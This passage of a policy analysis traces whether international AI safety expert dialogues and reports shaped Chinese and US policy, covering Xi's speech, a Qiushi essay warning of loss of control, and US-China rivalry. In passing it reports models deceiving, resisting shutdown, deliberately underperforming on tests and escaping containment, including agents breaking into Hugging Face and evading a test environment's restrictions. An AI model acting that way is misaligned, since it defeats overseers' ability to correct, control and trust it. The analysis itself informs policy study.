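| September 2026 | Version 3.0 | AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee; models may disobey and deceive |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | Leading models show signs of escaping human constraint, and AI might threaten human survival |

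The basic worry can't have come from IDAIS, because the ambassador, Zhang Jun, voiced it three months before the first dialogue. His image of a horse also lasted. Xi wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop with speed and stability, and the *Qiushi* essay used the image again. Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese experts whom foreign organisers often invite, had also warned the UN Security Council about extinction in July 2023, so he didn't need IDAIS to give him an official audience.

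The case for IDAIS's influence is stronger on the details. The 2024 framework mentioned self-replication and power-seeking six months after the Beijing participants had put both on their list and discussed it with senior officials. However, the framework also mentioned that AI might become self-aware, which was not on that list. Chinese scientists had been reading Western books about runaway AI since at least 2021, and the officials who drafted the framework could have taken the scenario from those books.

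The evidence is a little stronger for the 2026 version. MIRI reports that it covers deception by models, as well as industry reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately underperforming on tests and breaking out of containment. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue on deception, chairs the AI safety working group at TC260, the standards body that issued this version. A participant was therefore close to the decision, though this doesn't show that he wrote the passage. Recent events also gave the drafters good reason to include it. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times.

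### What Xi may have meant

Specialists disagree about how much to read into Xi's speech. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. He had raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI with goals of its own. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broad meaning of "control" that included preserving human judgement.

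A more practical explanation, from Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, is that safety seemed a distant problem to Chinese leaders when Chinese models were far behind, but those models are now close to the best. Lu thinks the leaders also want to show foreign audiences, such as the people who signed the Global Call, that Beijing understands their concerns. If so, the appeal affected Chinese policy even if no one in Beijing took its advice, perhaps by showing officials what a respectable AI power is now expected to worry about.

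Chinese experts could also have influenced Xi through ordinary domestic channels. Xue Lan, for example, advises the State Council. In January 2026, the same month as the Politburo session, the *People's Daily* published a conversation between Peng Fei and Zeng Yi (2026) about the danger of superintelligent AI. Zeng said it would be better to slow down slightly and build solid safety foundations than to rush. The Party's own newspaper evidently considered this opinion acceptable. But Xue and Zeng would probably have had these platforms even if IDAIS had never existed, so their influence can't simply be attributed to IDAIS.

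In the speech, Xi cited several Chinese initiatives but no expert statement. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system. These promises match the Group of 77's requests for capacity much more closely than they match anything from IDAIS. He also called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI. This resembles the emergency planning proposed in Venice, but governments already use that language for floods and epidemics.

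The chair's statement from the same conference, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), repeated the call for human control, asked leading companies to develop AI prudently, and proposed global crisis mechanisms against terrorists and organised criminals who misuse it. The London dialogue had dealt with similar threats three months earlier, but China has wanted cooperation against terrorism for decades, and the chair adopted none of the dialogue's more distinctive proposals, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The chair named only one of the four main expert initiatives, the UN Scientific Panel. Governments created that panel, so supporting it is diplomatically easy for them.

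### The *Qiushi* essay

The November essay contains the strongest warning. Qing Yuan wrote that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations, and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some readers regard the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November, which suggests that its editors did not regret publishing it.

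Qing Yuan credited Xi and mentioned the UN, the G20 and several regional groups, but not IDAIS, the Singapore Consensus or the International AI Safety Report. The essay also called for safety red lines that nobody may cross. This doesn't necessarily echo the Beijing statement, because Chinese officials have long used "red line" for other limits, such as the minimum area of farmland, and Qing Yuan didn't specify what the lines for AI should be.

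The measures the essay proposes are mild compared with the danger it describes. It recommends that countries first build mutual trust through less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not call for a slowdown, which Zeng had suggested in the Party's newspaper ten months earlier, or for the outside approval of powerful models that the Venice signatories had proposed. Chinese officials seem to have accepted much of the scientists' account of the danger but little of what IDAIS wanted governments to do about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly describes Chinese policymakers as seeing AI largely as powerful but governable.

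Still, the official language has had some practical effect inside China. In 2024 a framework document described loss of control as a future scenario. By May 2026 regulators were telling agent developers to improve their ability to intervene when an agent misbehaves. Those developers now have a reason to hire engineers for that work, regardless of where officials first got the idea.

### Uses of the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

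The influence of a research agenda should be easier to trace than that of a warning, because a funder might copy the agenda's categories into a call for proposals. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has headings distinctive enough to trace, including "secure evaluation infrastructure". No funder has been shown to have used them to award money, but this is weak evidence against influence, since grant officers don't usually list everything they read and this second edition is only five months old. Campaigners supporting the Global Call have already quoted the first edition on the importance of technical red lines and risk thresholds, although its contributors had agreed only that researchers should study how to set and measure such limits.

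The International AI Safety Report's influence on governments is difficult to trace. It makes no policy recommendations, so a government can act on its evidence without adopting any of its language. A minister who reads about failing safeguards could decide to regulate open models, subsidise research or do nothing, and any of these would be consistent with the report.

Researchers' use of the report is easier to trace than governments'. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, used its definition of loss of control as the basis for a plan to contain an AI system that has already escaped and to limit the damage if containment fails. Segun and colleagues had earlier used the first edition's risk categories for their African agenda. All of these researchers already worked on the subject.

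The most promising official link is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025, six months after the first edition of Bengio's report. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code, and presumably drew on the report's evidence. But the European Union had passed the AI Act, which required the code, before that edition came out, and Bengio could have given the same advice without chairing the report.

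Ideas have also passed from governments to the report. According to Xu, the 2026 edition highlighted version 2.0 of China's safety framework as an example of structured guidance. So when a Chinese regulation and the report use similar terms, the report's writers may have learned from the regulator.

The best evidence that the report influenced governments in the Global South remains the Indian technology minister's foreword to the 2026 edition, but the Delhi declaration that month did not reflect his praise. African governments with nominees on the advisory panel have not visibly taken up the report's main concerns at home either. The report may still have had less visible effects, such as prompting an official in Kigali to ask a supplier harder questions, but a large effect on policy seems unlikely so far.

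### Rivalry between the two largest AI powers

The United States has become more hostile to international bodies while the experts have been trying to build them. It refused to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

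On 16 November, the day the *Qiushi* essay appeared online, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Qing Yuan blamed export controls for the distrust that hinders efforts to assess risks jointly and limit military AI. American officials have also accused Chinese companies of stealing AI technology, including by training on the outputs of American models to copy them. China calls the accusations groundless. A Chinese laboratory that shares its safety tests with Americans now has to consider whether the Americans will use the results against it.

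Officials in China and the United States describe each other's models as a threat. In September China's state security minister warned that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI endangered Chinese infrastructure, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". Each government treats the other's AI as a safety problem and its own lead as part of the solution. This is roughly the opposite of what the Venice signatories had asked for, which was to separate safety from rivalry.

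China's alternative institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, may also leave out major countries. Governments signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026, mainly to help developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of the research company Trivium China told DigiChina that she wouldn't believe the organization was gaining traction until a broader range of countries had joined.

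### Open channels or easy credit

Supporters of expert contact argue that scientists who know one another can help when governments are ready to talk. They mostly don't claim that each statement produces a law. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wants direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers can share safety information. The Hugging Face break-in made the need for them fairly obvious. If a Chinese agent caused a similar incident at an American hospital, someone would need to reach a contact in Beijing, and it would help if the two already knew each other.

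Official contact between the US and China has recently grown. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should remain involved in military decisions that use AI. Two years earlier, Xi and Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The Beijing red lines had covered neither subject, and there is no evidence that an IDAIS participant helped negotiate either agreement. The private dialogues also had much better access to senior officials in China than in Washington, which is a serious weakness in a channel meant to connect the two governments.

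A sceptic would say that such agreements give leaders credit without obliging them to do anything. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent listed the military agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. In the same interview, he first said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later said it covered the launch of major military operations. A drone that chose and attacked one lorry would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

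Older promises support the sceptics. In 2021 all of UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, and the practice has continued. But critics can quote even a vague promise when a government ignores it, and such a promise can sometimes become a rule, as the Chinese guidelines on agents suggest. Expert contact is probably most useful at that stage, because someone has to turn "human involvement" into a requirement that an engineer can implement and an inspector can check.

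Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published a definition of a major military operation and gave somebody the right to verify compliance, the agreement would be hard to dismiss as an easy way to get credit. If scientists from the dialogues had helped draft the agreement, that would be much better evidence that their private channel works than anything it has produced so far.
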